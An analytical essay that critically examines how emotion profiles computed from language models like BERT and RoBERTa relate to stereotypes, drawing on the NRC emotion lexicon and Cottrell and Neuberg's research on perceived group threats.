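# Emotional associations and stereotypes in language models: what one shows about the other, and what subtle biases do

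## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are computer programs that predict words. Developers train them on very large collections of human writing, from which they learn grammar, facts and patterns in how people write about one another. Some of these patterns are emotional. When researchers had two models complete questions about social groups, the words they produced included *phony* and *rabid* for liberals, *crumbling* for Greece, and *reliable* and *noble* for husbands. These results raise the questions of whether such loaded words amount to a stereotype and whether they affect anyone.

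Those examples come from *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021). The paper answers both questions, stating that strong emotions are "not evidence of stereotypes per se" but do suggest "powerful effects of subtle biases" in the model.

The denial rests on a finding from psychology. In a 2005 study by Catherine Cottrell and Steven Neuberg, feminists and African Americans both drew anger, but people perceived feminists as a threat to their values and African Americans as a threat to property. This shows only that an emotion doesn't identify a particular stereotype; there may well be one behind the anger in both cases. Choenni and colleagues go on to use emotions as a "good starting point" for finding stereotypes, so "per se" should be read as a real qualification.

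The word "effects" is harder because it can mean two things. The first is a effect within the model. Naming a group makes many words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, and hardly anybody would notice one such shift alone. Counting a few hundred of the most likely words by the emotions they are associated with gives an emotion profile, a list of scores showing what share of those words is tied to fear, disgust, joy and so on. In this sense, a lopsided profile would be the powerful effect, and the many small word-level biases would be its cause. The second meaning is what happens when people use the model. For example, a program might sort job applications differently, or a reader might come away thinking worse of a group.

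Choenni and colleagues retrieved words from models, compared emotion profiles between models, and tracked how the profiles shifted after further training on news articles. They did not measure outward effects. They say in their introduction that a model's choice of words may sway an audience and so spread stereotypes, but they cite earlier work for this and do not test it. The sentence comes close to describing their results if read inwardly, but it is a conjecture if read outwardly. A casual reader will probably read it outwardly, since "powerful effects" normally means effects on people.

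### Language models, in 2021 and now

A language model uses its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, to calculate how probable each possible word is at a given place in a text. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word the writer used, then adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable next time. The smallest model in the 2021 study had 110 million parameters and the largest had 550 million.

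BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a *masked* model. The paper that introduced it, *BERT* (2018), takes the idea from the cloze test, a fill-in-the-gap exercise. Training hides some of the words in each passage (about 15%, according to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023)), and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. This also makes such a model easy to probe. A researcher can give it "Why are parents so …?" and it returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, some 30,000 in BERT's case, with *strict* perhaps near the top. The researcher then reads the top of the list, which is a ranking of words rather than a statement of opinion.

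Training usually has two stages. *Pretraining*, the longer stage, uses general text. BERT learned from 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia, and its successor RoBERTa learned from 160 gigabytes, which added news and web pages. BART, a third model in the study, learned from the same text as RoBERTa but by repairing damaged passages. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the pretrained parameters by training on a smaller collection chosen for a particular purpose. This can alter what the model has already learned. Choenni and colleagues found that a single pass through a few thousand news articles shifted the emotion profiles.

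These models are no longer the public face of AI. BERT fills in missing words well but is poorly suited to writing continuous text, though *Multimodal Deep Learning* notes that small models like it were still used as general tools in 2023. Today's familiar systems are chat models, which write answers word by word. After pretraining, developers train them further to be helpful in conversation and, usually, to avoid offensive or dangerous answers. Meta's developers, for instance, trained Llama-2 to decline requests involving crime, hateful content or unqualified professional advice.

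In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) prompted seven chat models with "Why are …" and eleven similar openings, each applied to about 170 social groups. Llama-2 refused roughly 72% of the prompts, and Starling only 7%. Toxic answers were rare. Six models gave a dozen or fewer in some two thousand attempts, while Falcon gave 162. These low rates depended partly on the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as one turn in a conversation. Toxic stereotyping rose sharply across the models when the researchers removed it.

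A newer test points the same way, though its results are mixed. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, tried about 45,000 prompts on seven chat models. In their opening example, a model declines to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar, a member of a historically oppressed Indian caste, should lead a temple committee. The same model fills in *Brahmin* when given a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred" with the caste left blank. They conclude that models counter stereotypes when a question is openly about bias and reproduce them when it is not. But when asked openly to choose between groups, the models refused only 16% of the time, and 98% of the answers they gave were stereotypical. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave stereotypical answers more often on those open choices (100%) than on sentence completion (57%).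 The form of the question still changes the measured amount of stereotyping a great deal. A result from a gap-filling test of BERT therefore does not automatically apply to a chat assistant, and a chat assistant's refusals do not prove that the underlying associations have gone.

### Belief, feeling and behaviour

In everyday speech, "stereotype" and "prejudice" mean nearly the same thing, and early psychologists encouraged this usage. In the 1930s, Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly had Princeton students pick the traits they thought fitted each of ten racial and ethnic groups. In a follow-up, the groups came out in the same order whether ranked by how much people liked them or by how desirable their supposed traits were.

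Psychologists now distinguish between stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination. In *The Psychology of Stereotyping*, Schneider (2004) uses "stereotype" for the beliefs people have about others because of a category they belong to, "prejudice" for the feelings, and "discrimination" for the behaviour. A landlord who thinks students are noisy holds a stereotype. If he dislikes students, he is prejudiced, and if he turns one away for being a student, he discriminates. Schneider adds that discrimination has to be *unjustified*. Few people would use the word for a university that turns down applicants with very low test scores, but Schneider admits that people will disagree about when behaviour is unjustified.

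In a common model, beliefs produce feelings and feelings produce behaviour. Schneider's own illustration undermines this model a little. Donna believes that gay men seduce boys, so she feels hostile to gay men and votes accordingly. But when pressed, she has no evidence for the belief beyond stories she has heard, which suggests that the hostility came first and the belief was there to justify it. A stereotype also need not bring any strong feeling with it, since there are, as Schneider puts it, "cool as well as red-hot beliefs".

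### Does a stereotype have to be false?

Choenni and colleagues define a stereotype as a preconceived idea that "(incorrectly) attributes general characteristics" to everyone in a group. The brackets leave open the old dispute over whether a stereotype has to be incorrect.

In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, the philosopher Lawrence Blum (2004) reserves the word "stereotype" for false or misleading generalizations that people hold in a way largely immune to counterevidence. Suppose someone grows up being told that Midwesterners are unfriendly, travels there, finds them no different from anyone else, and drops the idea. On Blum's account, that person held an unwarranted generalization but not a stereotype. Someone who held the stereotype would have failed to notice the friendly Midwesterners or treated them as exceptions. A person can also hold a stereotype without fully believing it. A white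 pedestrian who grips her bag when a Black man passes may never have put any view of Black men into words, but Blum still counts the association as a stereotype she holds. He thinks the narrow definition makes it easier to separate bad generalizations from sound ones, a distinction that matters for both knowledge and morals, though he does not call broader definitions wrong.

Erin Beeghly, also a philosopher, thinks falsity should not be part of the definition of a stereotype. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, she uses *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case, to show why this can matter. The law at issue made it harder for American fathers than for American mothers to pass citizenship to a child born abroad outside marriage. Justice Kennedy held that mothers really do have a better chance of forming a bond with the child, and concluded, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor,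 dissenting, answered that a stereotype can have empirical support and still be an impermissible basis for law. Beeghly argues that if stereotypes are false by definition, anyone with a supporting statistic escapes the charge of stereotyping, even where the generalization helps to keep a group subordinate. Her earlier paper, *What is a Stereotype?* (2015), defends a "descriptive view", which does not define stereotypes as morally or intellectually defective.

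A drawback of the broad definition is that it counts everyone as having been stereotyped, as Puddifoot (2026) observes in *Book Review*, an assessment of Beeghly's 2025 book on the subject. That makes it hard to decide whose experience should determine which cases are wrong. Even so, Puddifoot also prefers a neutral definition. *Replies to Contributors* (2025) defines stereotypes as social attitudes that associate some groups more strongly than others with a trait. The comparison between groups matters because nearly all homeless people have five toes on each foot, as Schneider points out, yet nobody's stereotype of homeless people includes toes, since everyone else has them too.

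From here on, *stereotype* has the neutral sense of a general idea that attributes a trait to the members of a social group, whether or not the idea is true or flattering. I use this sense because the words a language model produces don't show whether a generalization is true or how it would fare against counterevidence, so identifying a stereotype under Blum's definition would take a separate inquiry. In the neutral sense, calling something a stereotype is not an accusation, and anyone who thinks a given stereotype does harm has to show the harm. *Association* is a weaker term for a tendency, in a person or a model, to link a group with a word, trait or feeling more than one would expect from chance or from comparison groups.

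Under these definitions, feeling and stereotype can occur separately, and the 2021 results include an example of each. The words RoBERTa produced for homosexuals included *gross* and *appalling*, which convey disgust but attribute no specific trait. (Blum makes a similar point about ethnic slurs, which demean a group without describing it.) BERT linked Romania with being good at gymnastics, a clear stereotype that evokes little feeling in most people.

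### Where the views part

Examples like these show only what is possible, and researchers disagree about how much an emotion toward a group usually reveals about beliefs about that group. Some treat an emotion such as fear of a group as a symptom of particular beliefs about it. Others expect feeling and belief to vary separately, which would make the emotion a poor guide to the belief. In other cases, the emotion is one attributed to the group. "Women are sad," for example, already looks like a stereotype, without any inference from emotion to belief.

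Another disagreement is about what a model's internals imply about its behavior. An *encoded bias* is a group difference in a model's internal representations or word probabilities. A *bias in use* is a group difference in what a system does on a task, such as classifying texts or ranking applicants. RoBERTa might rank *rabid* high for liberals, yet a program that uses it to sort letters to a newspaper might treat letters from liberals and conservatives alike. Whether encoded bias predicts bias in use has to be measured, and the 2021 experiments were not designed to do that.

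Even if a subtle bias affects behaviour, its effect on any single decision may be too small to detect. Over millions of decisions, that effect might add up to a serious disadvantage for a group, or larger influences on each decision might outweigh it.

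## How an emotion profile is computed from a language model

To build an emotion profile, Choenni and colleagues collected the words a model supplies for a group, looked them up in an emotion dictionary and counted the labels. Several details of this method limit what a profile can reveal about a stereotype.

### Getting the words

For a group of people such as parents, the researchers gave the model five unfinished questions:

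- Why are parents so …?
- What makes parents so …?
- How come parents are so …?
- Why are parents always so …?
- Why are all parents so …?

The questions about countries were nearly the same, with the last one changed to "Why are all people in Greece so …?" The wording came from another part of the study, in which the researchers entered the questions into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected about 2,000 suggested endings as a sample of the stereotypes people express in their searches. Longer questions produced few suggestions, probably because people keep their searches short.

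For each question, Choenni and colleagues kept the 200 words that the model ranked as most probable. This gave 1,000 entries per group, but many words came up under more than one question, so there were about 300 to 350 different words. The researchers take the overlap as a sign that the results are robust to the wording of the question.

The overlap is a weak sign because two of the questions differ from the first by a single word, *always* or *all*, so similar answers are expected. Some of the overlap may also be unrelated to the group, since words like *important* and *bad* fit after "so" whoever the question is about. The researchers do not report how many of one group's words also turned up for the other groups.

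### The emotion dictionary

The dictionary is the NRC Emotion Lexicon, named after the National Research Council of Canada. Mohammad and Turney (2011), in *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, sort its English words into ten categories. Eight are emotions (joy, sadness, trust, disgust, fear, anger, surprise and anticipation), and the other two, positive and negative, are what they call sentiments. Each word has a 1 or a 0 in each category. For example, *selfish* has a 1 for anger, disgust and negative, while *vocal* has a 0 in all ten.

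Choenni and colleagues mistakenly call the emotions "Ekman's eight basic emotions", after the psychologist Paul Ekman. Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, explain that Ekman's list has six emotions and that they took their eight from another psychologist, Robert Plutchik, who adds trust and anticipation. They preferred Plutchik's list partly because most of Ekman's emotions are negative, and they don't claim that it is more fundamental. The mistake doesn't affect the calculations, but it means that trust, the emotion BART linked with husbands, is not one of Ekman's.

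To make the lexicon, Mohammad and Turney paid online workers four cents a word. Five people judged each word. They first picked its nearest synonym from four options, to show that they knew it, and then rated how strongly it was associated with each emotion: not at all, weakly, moderately or strongly. The researchers counted "not at all" and "weakly" as 0 and "moderately" and "strongly" as 1, then took the majority vote.

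In a pilot, Mohammad and Turney also tried asking whether a word *evokes* an emotion instead of whether it is *associated* with one. All five annotators gave the same answer 56% of the time with "evokes" and 61% of the time with "associated". Mohammad and Turney suspect that "evokes" makes people draw on their own experience, while "associated" makes them think of what is widely accepted. A 1 for fear therefore means that most annotators thought the word goes with fear, whether or not it made them feel afraid.

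The lexicon also has a single fear category, regardless of who is afraid, so a profile mixes emotion toward a group with emotion attributed to it. For example, RoBERTa's words for Puerto Rico, which scored relatively high on fear and sadness, included *armed* and *battered*. Outsiders may fear a place described as armed, while *battered* maySuggest that the people living there are afraid.

Agreement between the annotators was modest even with the better question. Mohammad and Turney measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa averaged 0.29 across the eight emotions, with 0.39 for anger, 0.31 for disgust, 0.24 for trust and 0.14 for anticipation. It was 0.62 for whether a word is negative. Kappa can understate agreement when most answers fall into one category, as they did here. Still, a profile's negative score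 is probably more reliable than its separate scores for anger, fear and disgust.

The negative emotions also overlap heavily within the lexicon. When the annotators rated words that an older lexicon lists under anger, 83% of the words received an anger label and 53% received a disgust label. So a group that scores high on anger will tend to score high on disgust too, regardless of the model's particular associations with that group.

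Some entries are odd. Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, found *tree* and *mosque* under anger, and *fat* and *lesbian* under both disgust and sadness. They estimate, without a full count, that errors and biases of this sort affect about 5% of the entries. This is a problem when the lexicon is used to detect prejudice. If a model completed a question about feminists with *lesbian*, the disgust score for feminists would rise because of what a few annotators thought in 2010. The lexicon also doesn't separate parts of speech, so the sadness label that suits the verb *console* also applies to the noun, a small table.

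The lexicon has no entry for roughly 25 to 30% of the words the models supplied. The researchers dropped those words, which left about 210 to 250 for each group. Zad and colleagues counted 14,182 entries in the lexicon, of which 9,719 have no emotion label. When a model supplies one of these unlabeled words, the word still counts toward the total and slightly lowers every emotion score.

### The formula

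The score for an emotion is the number of a group's covered words that have the label, divided by the number of covered words. For a group *g* and an emotion *e*:

score(*e*, *g*) = Σ NRC(*e*, *w*) ÷ |W(*g*)|

Here W(*g*) is the set of the group's words that appear in the lexicon, |W(*g*)| is the number of words in it, and NRC(*e*, *w*) is 1 if the lexicon labels word *w* with emotion *e* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over every word in the set. If 230 of a group's words appear in the lexicon and 46 of those are labeled with anger, the group's anger score is 46 ÷ 230, or 0.20.

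Repeating this for all ten categories gives the emotion profile, which is a vector, or ordered list, of ten numbers:

profile(*g*) = [fear, joy, sadness, trust, surprise, anticipation, disgust, anger, negative, positive]

The scores do not add up to 1, since a word can have several labels or none. With 230 words, each word changes a score by about 0.004, so it takes around ten words to change a group's score by four percentage points.

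### Different words, same profile

Two groups can have the same profile for quite different reasons. Here are two imaginary groups with three words each, using real entries from the lexicon:

| Group A | Group B | Emotion labels of both words |
|---|---|---|
| awful | bloody | anger, disgust, fear, sadness |
| fat | lesbian | disgust, sadness |
| vocal | flat | none |

Both groups score one third each on anger and fear, two thirds each on disgust and sadness, and zero on the other four emotions, although the first list describes people as unpleasant, overweight and outspoken, and the second as violent, lesbian and dull.

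The example leaves out the two sentiment scores, but even with them, different words can produce the same profile. Ten yes-or-no labels allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and the lexicon has over 14,000 words, so many words must share a combination. Swapping one such word for another with the same labels leaves all ten numbers unchanged. Readers therefore can't tell from a profile which words produced it, let alone identify a single stereotype. To do that, they have to read the words, as Choenni and colleagues do in their examples.

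The words completely determine the profile. RoBERTa supplied *rabid* for liberals, and the word's anger label came from a list that people had compiled years before. The researchers write of groups that "elicit" emotions and stereotypes that "evoke" them, but the method doesn't measure a separate emotional response to the words. A high anger score therefore restates the finding that the model supplied angry-sounding words, and can't count as separate evidence for it. In the human threat studies that inspired the method, people reported their feelings and their perceptions of threat separately, so researchers could test whether the two went together.

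### What "strong" means

In the formula Choenni and colleagues use, a "strong" emotion means that a high share of the words for a group are associated with that emotion, though the term naturally suggests that the model has something like intense feelings about the group.

The profile does not measure intensity. If *irritating* and *murderous* both have an anger label, each adds the same amount to the anger score. *Guilt by Association* (Raji and de Melo, 2021) compared the lexicon's labels with people's ratings of how intensely words convey each emotion. The overall correlation was 0.076, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This is partly because a yes-or-no label cannot rank two words that both have a yes. For example, *party* suggests more joy than *sea* does, though people may well associate both with joy. *The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon (NRC-EIL)* has graded ratings for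 the same eight emotions, with close to 10,000 entries. Averaging these ratings over a group's words would better match what most people mean by a strong emotion.

The profile also doesn't reflect how probable each of the top 200 words is. A model might give the first word a probability of 10% and the 200th a probability of 0.05%, and both would count once. A group could therefore have a very angry profile because of many words that the model would hardly ever produce, even though the few likely words were mild.

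A high share also doesn't mean that a model's association is firm. Testing that would require rephrasing the question, contradicting the model, or giving it information about particular members of the group, then checking whether it still gave the same words. The profile uses only a small set of related questions and does none of this.

Whether a share is high also depends on the emotion, because some emotions are linked to more adjectives than others. Among the common adjectives that Mohammad and Turney had people rate, 29% had a joy label but only 10% had one for disgust. A model that picked common adjectives at random would produce a profile with about three times as much joy as disgust. A group that scored 0.20 on both would have less joy than random picking would give and twice as much disgust. Comparing two groups on the same emotion avoids this problem, and Choenni and colleagues mostly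 do that, for instance when they write that some countries draw "relatively much" fear. They set no threshold above which an emotion counts as strong.

### The typicality score

Elsewhere in the paper, Choenni and colleagues do correct for words that a model would supply for anyone. They adapted the correction from earlier work by Keita Kurita and others on the pronouns *he* and *she*. It compares the probability of a word when the question names the group with its probability when a blank stands in the group's place:

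typicality = log [ P(*strict* | Why are parents so …?) ÷ P(*strict* | Why are [blank] so …?) ]

Suppose *strict* has a probability of 4% with *parents* in the question and 1% without. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. If *important* has a probability of 5% in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. *Strict* is therefore more typical of parents, even though *important* is more probable after "Why are parents so". A negative score means that naming parents makes a word less likely.

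The denominator is the chance of *strict* given whatever the model predicts could fill the blank in such a question. The researchers describe it as the chance of *strict* given any other group, but the blank need not be a group of people. The model could also fill it with *cats* or *prices*.

The correction changes which answers rank highest. For "Why are old people so bad with …?", a model's top four answers were *memory*, *math*, *money* and *children* by plain probability, but *memory*, *alcohol*, *technology* and *dates* after the researchers sorted them by typicality. *Technology* is surely closer to the usual stereotype than *math*. The researchers used the sorted lists to count how many of the search-engine stereotypes each model reproduced near the top. Most models did best on stereotypes of countries.

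The typicality score does not affect the emotion profiles. It only reorders the 200 words, which are selected by probability alone, and the profile counts each word equally regardless of its position.

This matters because the questions invite complaints. People usually ask why somebody is *always* a certain way when it bothers them. If a model tends to finish such questions with *annoying*, *rude* or *stupid* for nearly every group, those words raise every group's negative scores, and a high anger score for liberals may come more from the question than from the model's associations with liberals. Comparing groups within a model partly solves this, since words that two groups share cannot produce a difference between them. A more direct solution would be to compute a profile for the question with a blank in place of the group and subtract it from each group's profile. Sorting the model's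 entire vocabulary by typicality before cutting it to 200 words would also change which words count, but it would let in rare words whose probability had risen only slightly from almost zero.

### What the profiles looked like

In the base version of RoBERTa (most of the models come in "base" and "large" sizes), religious people and liberals scored mainly on anger. The model's words for Christians included *intense*, *misguided* and *perverse*. Homosexuals scored about as high on anger, and also scored on disgust and fear, with words such as *dirty*, *filthy* and *indecent*. The researchers could not compare this result with their own dataset, because the search engines had returned no stereotypical endings for gay people or other sexual minorities. They instead cite Cottrell and Neuberg's finding that people also feel relatively strong disgust toward gay men.

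That parallel makes the disgust result more believable, as does how plainly nasty the words are. But the lexicon often links the same words to both anger and disgust, so the informative result is that liberals had the anger without much disgust. The difference between the two groups is harder to attribute to the lexicon than either profile alone.

BART-base had weaker emotion scores overall, and its associations were more negative for liberals (*cowardly*, *greedy*, *hypocritical*) than for homosexuals. The multilingual models had far more positive associations for every group. Choenni and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data but did not investigate it. The paper presents all of these as illustrative examples, selected from some 380 groups.

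To compare two models systematically, the researchers tested whether the groups are arranged in the same way in both. Within each model, they measured how alike the profiles of each pair of groups are, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. This gives each group a list of its similarities to all the others. Liberals, for example, might be close to Christians and far from husbands. The researchers then compared each group's lists from the two models, using Spearman's correlation to check whether the other groups come in the same order in both lists (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The average correlation over all groups is the agreement between the models.

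The advantage of this method is that two models can agree perfectly even if one describes everyone more gloomily. But when most profiles look alike, for instance because they all contain complaint words, the similarities cluster near 1 and a few words may determine the ranking.

The highest agreement between any two models was 0.44, for RoBERTa-base and BART-base. This may be because they were trained on the same text. Their vocabularies are also the same size, about 50,000 entries, unlike those of BERT and the multilingual models. A model can fill the blank only with a single entry from its vocabulary, so the shared vocabulary size could also explain some of the agreement.

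Surprisingly, the base and large versions of the same model showed little or no correlation, although they were trained on the same text with the same task. On this measure, knowing which groups RoBERTa-base treats alike barely helps predict which groups RoBERTa-large treats alike.

### What news articles changed

The researchers then trained each of the five base models further, separately on articles from each of five outlets (the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart). Each run was a single pass through 4,354 articles in batches of eight, or about 540 adjustments to the model. This is very little training compared with the original.

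Some of the new words are what one would expect. After training on the *New Yorker*, RoBERTa-base associated the police with *cold*, *unreliable*, *deadly* and *inept*, and after training on Fox News with *polite*, *loyal*, *cautious* and *exceptional*. BERT-base associated black women with *violent* after training on Breitbart and Fox News but not on the other three outlets. After training on Reuters, it associated Russia with being good at hacking.

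The researchers used the same ranking method to compare each model's emotion profiles before and after further training on an outlet's text. Unchanged profiles would have a correlation of 1. For RoBERTa-base, which changed least of the five models, the correlation fell by between 0.08 and 0.49, depending on the outlet and the category of group. For the base version of XLM-R, it fell by between 0.30 and 0.86. The largest drop was for gender groups after training on the *New Yorker*, which left a correlation of about 0.14.

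These are large changes for so little training, and Choenni and colleagues conclude that attitudes encoded in a model can shift quickly with the content of its training text. Two of their results suggest caution about attributing the shifts to content. Training on fewer articles did not reliably produce smaller shifts, and about a thousand articles were enough to produce visible ones. Also, Reuters caused the largest shifts in BERT-base in eight of the nine categories, although the ratings they used place it in the political centre. Training on Reuters also weakened the emotions in RoBERTa-base.

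So part of the shift in the profiles may come from further training of any kind, or from the dry style of a news agency, rather than from new opinions about the groups. A useful control would be to train the model on the same number of passages from, say, gardening manuals or its original training text. If that moved the profiles as much as Fox News did, we could learn little about Fox News from the size of the shift. The individual words would still be interesting, since gardening manuals are unlikely to make a model associate the police with "inept". But the researchers chose those examples because they were interesting, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about the newspapers from them.

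### Do the models differ, or is the measure unreliable?

Choenni and colleagues regard the mismatch between base and large models as "strong evidence" that modelling decisions other than the choice of training data affect what models learn about groups. If they are right, a developer could clean the training text carefully and still not know what the finished model associates with each group.

Their reading is plausible. A larger model has more parameters and can pick up rarer patterns, so it might well learn different things from the same text. But one would still expect more than near-zero agreement, because both versions were trained on the same books and articles about the same groups, and at least the cruder associations should survive a change of size. It is reasonable to suspect the measure, since unreliable measures weaken correlations even between closely related things. This one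 has several weaknesses: people only moderately agreed on the labels, some of the words would come up for any group, and the ranking may depend on small differences.

The measure captures more than noise, which would not produce an average correlation of 0.44 across some 380 groups. RoBERTa-base's results after the news training also usually had a correlation of about 0.8 with its earlier results, so for that model at least, a modest change leaves most of the pattern intact. The other models' results were less stable. The study has only one copy of each model, so it can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs. I think the result is a good reason to investigate design choices, but well short of strong evidence about them.

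Repeating the measurement would settle the matter. One way is to keep the model fixed, write new questions that differ from the first set by more than a word such as *always* or *all*, compute the profiles again, and correlate them with the originals. If RoBERTa-base's two sets of profiles correlate poorly, that inconsistency is enough to explain why its profiles differ from RoBERTa-large's.

If it is consistent with itself, a second test keeps the questions fixed and repeats the training. The researcher would train several copies of the base model on the same text, each from different random starting values, and do the same for the large model. If copies of the same size agree closely but the two sizes still disagree, Choenni and colleagues would be right that something about the design matters. If copies of the same size disagree as much as base and large do, the profiles would depend mainly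 on chance in training and little on the design. The paper reports neither test, and its only check on stability is the overlap in words between the five questions.

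## The view that an emotion toward a group points to a stereotype

Someone who fears a group usually expects its members to do harm, and someone who envies a group usually thinks its members have done well. If particular emotions regularly come from particular beliefs, an observer can infer the belief from the emotion. This is the best argument for treating an emotion toward a group as a clue to a stereotype. Social psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence for it, but from people rather than language models.

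### From threat to emotion to action

The argument builds on appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion depends on how a person interprets an event. A figure stepping out of a dark alley looks dangerous and causes fear, while the theft of a car causes anger. Each emotion also prepares people to respond usefully, since fear makes them want to escape and anger makes them want to get the car back.

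Cottrell and Neuberg (2005), in *Different Emotional Reactions to Different Groups*, use these examples and extend the idea from individuals to groups. They argue that humans evolved to depend on their groups, so people should react to a threat to the group much as they react to a threat to themselves. A person who thinks that outsiders are taking the group's jobs should feel anger and an urge to attack. Someone who thinks the outsiders carry a disease should feel disgust and avoid them, and someone who thinks they are violent should feel fear and try to protect themselves.

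A perceived threat is a relation between two groups ("they endanger us"), while a stereotype attributes a trait to one of them ("they are aggressive"). Cottrell and Neuberg suspect that the two are closely connected, and that people call a group aggressive because they see it as a danger, or lazy because they think it contributes less than its share. This is plausible, but their questionnaire covered threats and not traits, so the last step from threat to stereotype rests on their judgement.

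### Nine groups and ten threats

The participants, 235 European American students at Arizona State University, rated nine groups: activist feminists, African Americans, Asian Americans, European Americans, fundamentalist Christians, other Christians, gay men, Mexican Americans and Native Americans. For each group, they reported on nine-point scales how much they liked or disliked it, how strongly they felt various emotions when thinking about it, and how much they agreed that it posed each of ten threats to American citizens and society. Cottrell and Neuberg subtracted each student's ratings of European Americans from that student's ratings of the other groups, to correct for students who give every group high ratings.

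On a scale of dislike minus liking, the students' scores for activist feminists (3.38), fundamentalist Christians (3.37) and gay men (2.78) differed by no more than chance could explain, yet the students reported clearly different mixtures of emotions toward the three groups. The same was true of African Americans (1.14), Asian Americans (0.89) and Native Americans (0.76). The view depends on this result, because if every disliked group drew the same mixture of bad feelings, the mixture could not show what people believed about any particular group.

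Cottrell and Neuberg then tested whether the threats predicted the emotions. The ten threats were too closely correlated to analyse one by one, so they sorted them into four classes:

- *Obstacles* covers six threats: to economic resources, property, personal freedoms, social coordination and trust, and the threat from a group that chooses not to return favours.
- *Contamination* covers disease and opposing values.
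- *Physical danger* is a class of its own.
- *Inability to reciprocate* describes a group that cannot return favours, for reasons outside its control.

They used multiple regression, which estimates how much an emotion rises with one class of threat while the other three stay constant. The coefficient for obstacles and anger was 0.58, so a student who perceived obstacles one standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread) more strongly than another tended to be 0.58 standard deviations angrier. Each analysis used only one randomly selected group per student, and the coefficients are averages over 50 such selections.

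| Emotion | How many of the ten threats the theory connects with it | Average coefficients for expected links |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | all ten | obstacles 0.58, contamination 0.11 |
| Fear | seven | physical danger 0.37, obstacles 0.30 |
| Disgust | four | obstacles 0.36, contamination 0.35 |
| Pity | two | contamination 0.20, inability to reciprocate 0.17 |
| Envy | one (economic) | obstacles 0.18 |

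Each emotion rose with the threat that was supposed to cause it, which supports the theory. Perceived threats also explained far more of the variation in the students' emotions than the group's identity did, and the group's identity explained even less once the analysis accounted for the threats. So the emotions seem to depend more on what people believe about a group than on which group it is.

### Working backwards from the emotion

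These coefficients measure how well a threat predicts an emotion, but interpreting an emotion requires knowing how well it predicts a threat. An emotion can be weak evidence of a threat even when the threat strongly predicts the emotion. For example, in a town where workers hose down the streets every morning, a wet street is poor evidence of rain, even though rain nearly always makes the street wet.

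Anger has the largest coefficient in the table, but it narrows down the belief less than any other emotion. Cottrell and Neuberg expected anger to accompany nearly every perceived threat, since any threat gets in the way of something people want. In their data, physical danger and the inability to reciprocate did not independently predict anger, but the two remaining classes still cover eight of the ten threats.

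Disgust rose as steeply with obstacles as with contamination, although it should be more specific. Cottrell and Neuberg write that no threat expected to play a secondary role predicted an emotion better than the main threat did. That is true only if one ignores small differences, because obstacles come out 0.01 ahead of the main threat for disgust, and contamination comes out 0.03 ahead for pity. Either way, one cannot tell from a student's disgust which class of threat the student perceives.

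This explains how feminists and African Americans can both draw anger, as in Choenni and colleagues' example. Before collecting the data, Cottrell and Neuberg suspected that students would see activist feminists as a threat to values and personal freedoms, and African Americans as a threat to physical safety, property and reciprocity. The students rated the two groups as about equally threatening in general (0.76 and 0.87 points above European Americans), but they perceived different patterns of specific threats. Losing freedom and losing property can both make people angry because both are obstacles. A student's anger toward a group therefore doesn't show whether the student sees its members as campaigners or as thieves.

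Other emotions can help separate such cases. The theory would predict that the students also feared African Americans, whom they saw as a threat to their safety, and felt disgust at feminists, whom they saw as a threat to their values. If so, the two combinations of emotions would differ even though both included anger. A full profile of emotions should therefore be a better clue than any one emotion.

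Cottrell and Neuberg's data also allow a test of this. For each of the 36 possible pairs of groups, they calculated how far apart the two groups were in the ten threats and in five emotions. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.41, so groups that seemed to pose similar threats tended to draw similar emotions. But differences in threat accounted for only about 17% of the variation in emotional differences (0.41 squared). The reported p-value of 0.013 is probably too low, because each group appears in eight of the pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

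Threats and emotions matched more closely when Cottrell and Neuberg sorted the groups into clusters. They found five clusters based on threats, then set the number of emotion clusters to five as well, and eight of the nine groups were grouped the same way. The exception was Asian Americans, who clustered with Native Americans on threats because students thought both groups held values at odds with the American mainstream. They clustered with European Americans on emotions because students reported hardly any threat-related feelings toward Asian Americans, despite disliking them somewhat. Cottrell and Neuberg suggest that students may have been unwilling to admit to envy. Whatever the reason, reporting little emotion toward a group does not show that people have no stereotype of it.

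All of this evidence comes from a single questionnaire in which the same students rated both threats and emotions. As Cottrell and Neuberg acknowledge, it cannot show that the perceived threats came before the emotions. A student who already disliked a group might have agreed that it was threatening to justify the dislike. Cottrell and Neuberg propose a stronger test with invented groups, where researchers could vary the threat and then measure the emotion.

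### Emotions that belong to the observer's group

Intergroup emotions theory, which Eliot Smith proposed in 1993 and later developed with Diane Mackie, concerns the person who has the emotion. People belong to many groups at once, and what they feel toward another group depends on which of their own they have in mind. Mackie, Smith and Ray (2008) report in *Intergroup Emotions and Intergroup Relations* that students often feel angry at the police and have little respect for them when they think of themselves as students, but feel less anger and more respect when they think of themselves as American citizens. People felt more anger at Muslims as Americans than as students, although Muslims counted as outsiders in both cases.

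These people probably did not change their minds about what police officers are like between questions. More likely, a different belief became relevant. A student may believe both that the police break up parties and that they catch burglars, and the first belief matters more when the person is thinking as a student. The emotion is then a clue to a belief about how the police affect the group the person is identifying with, and an observer has to know which group that is to interpret the emotion.

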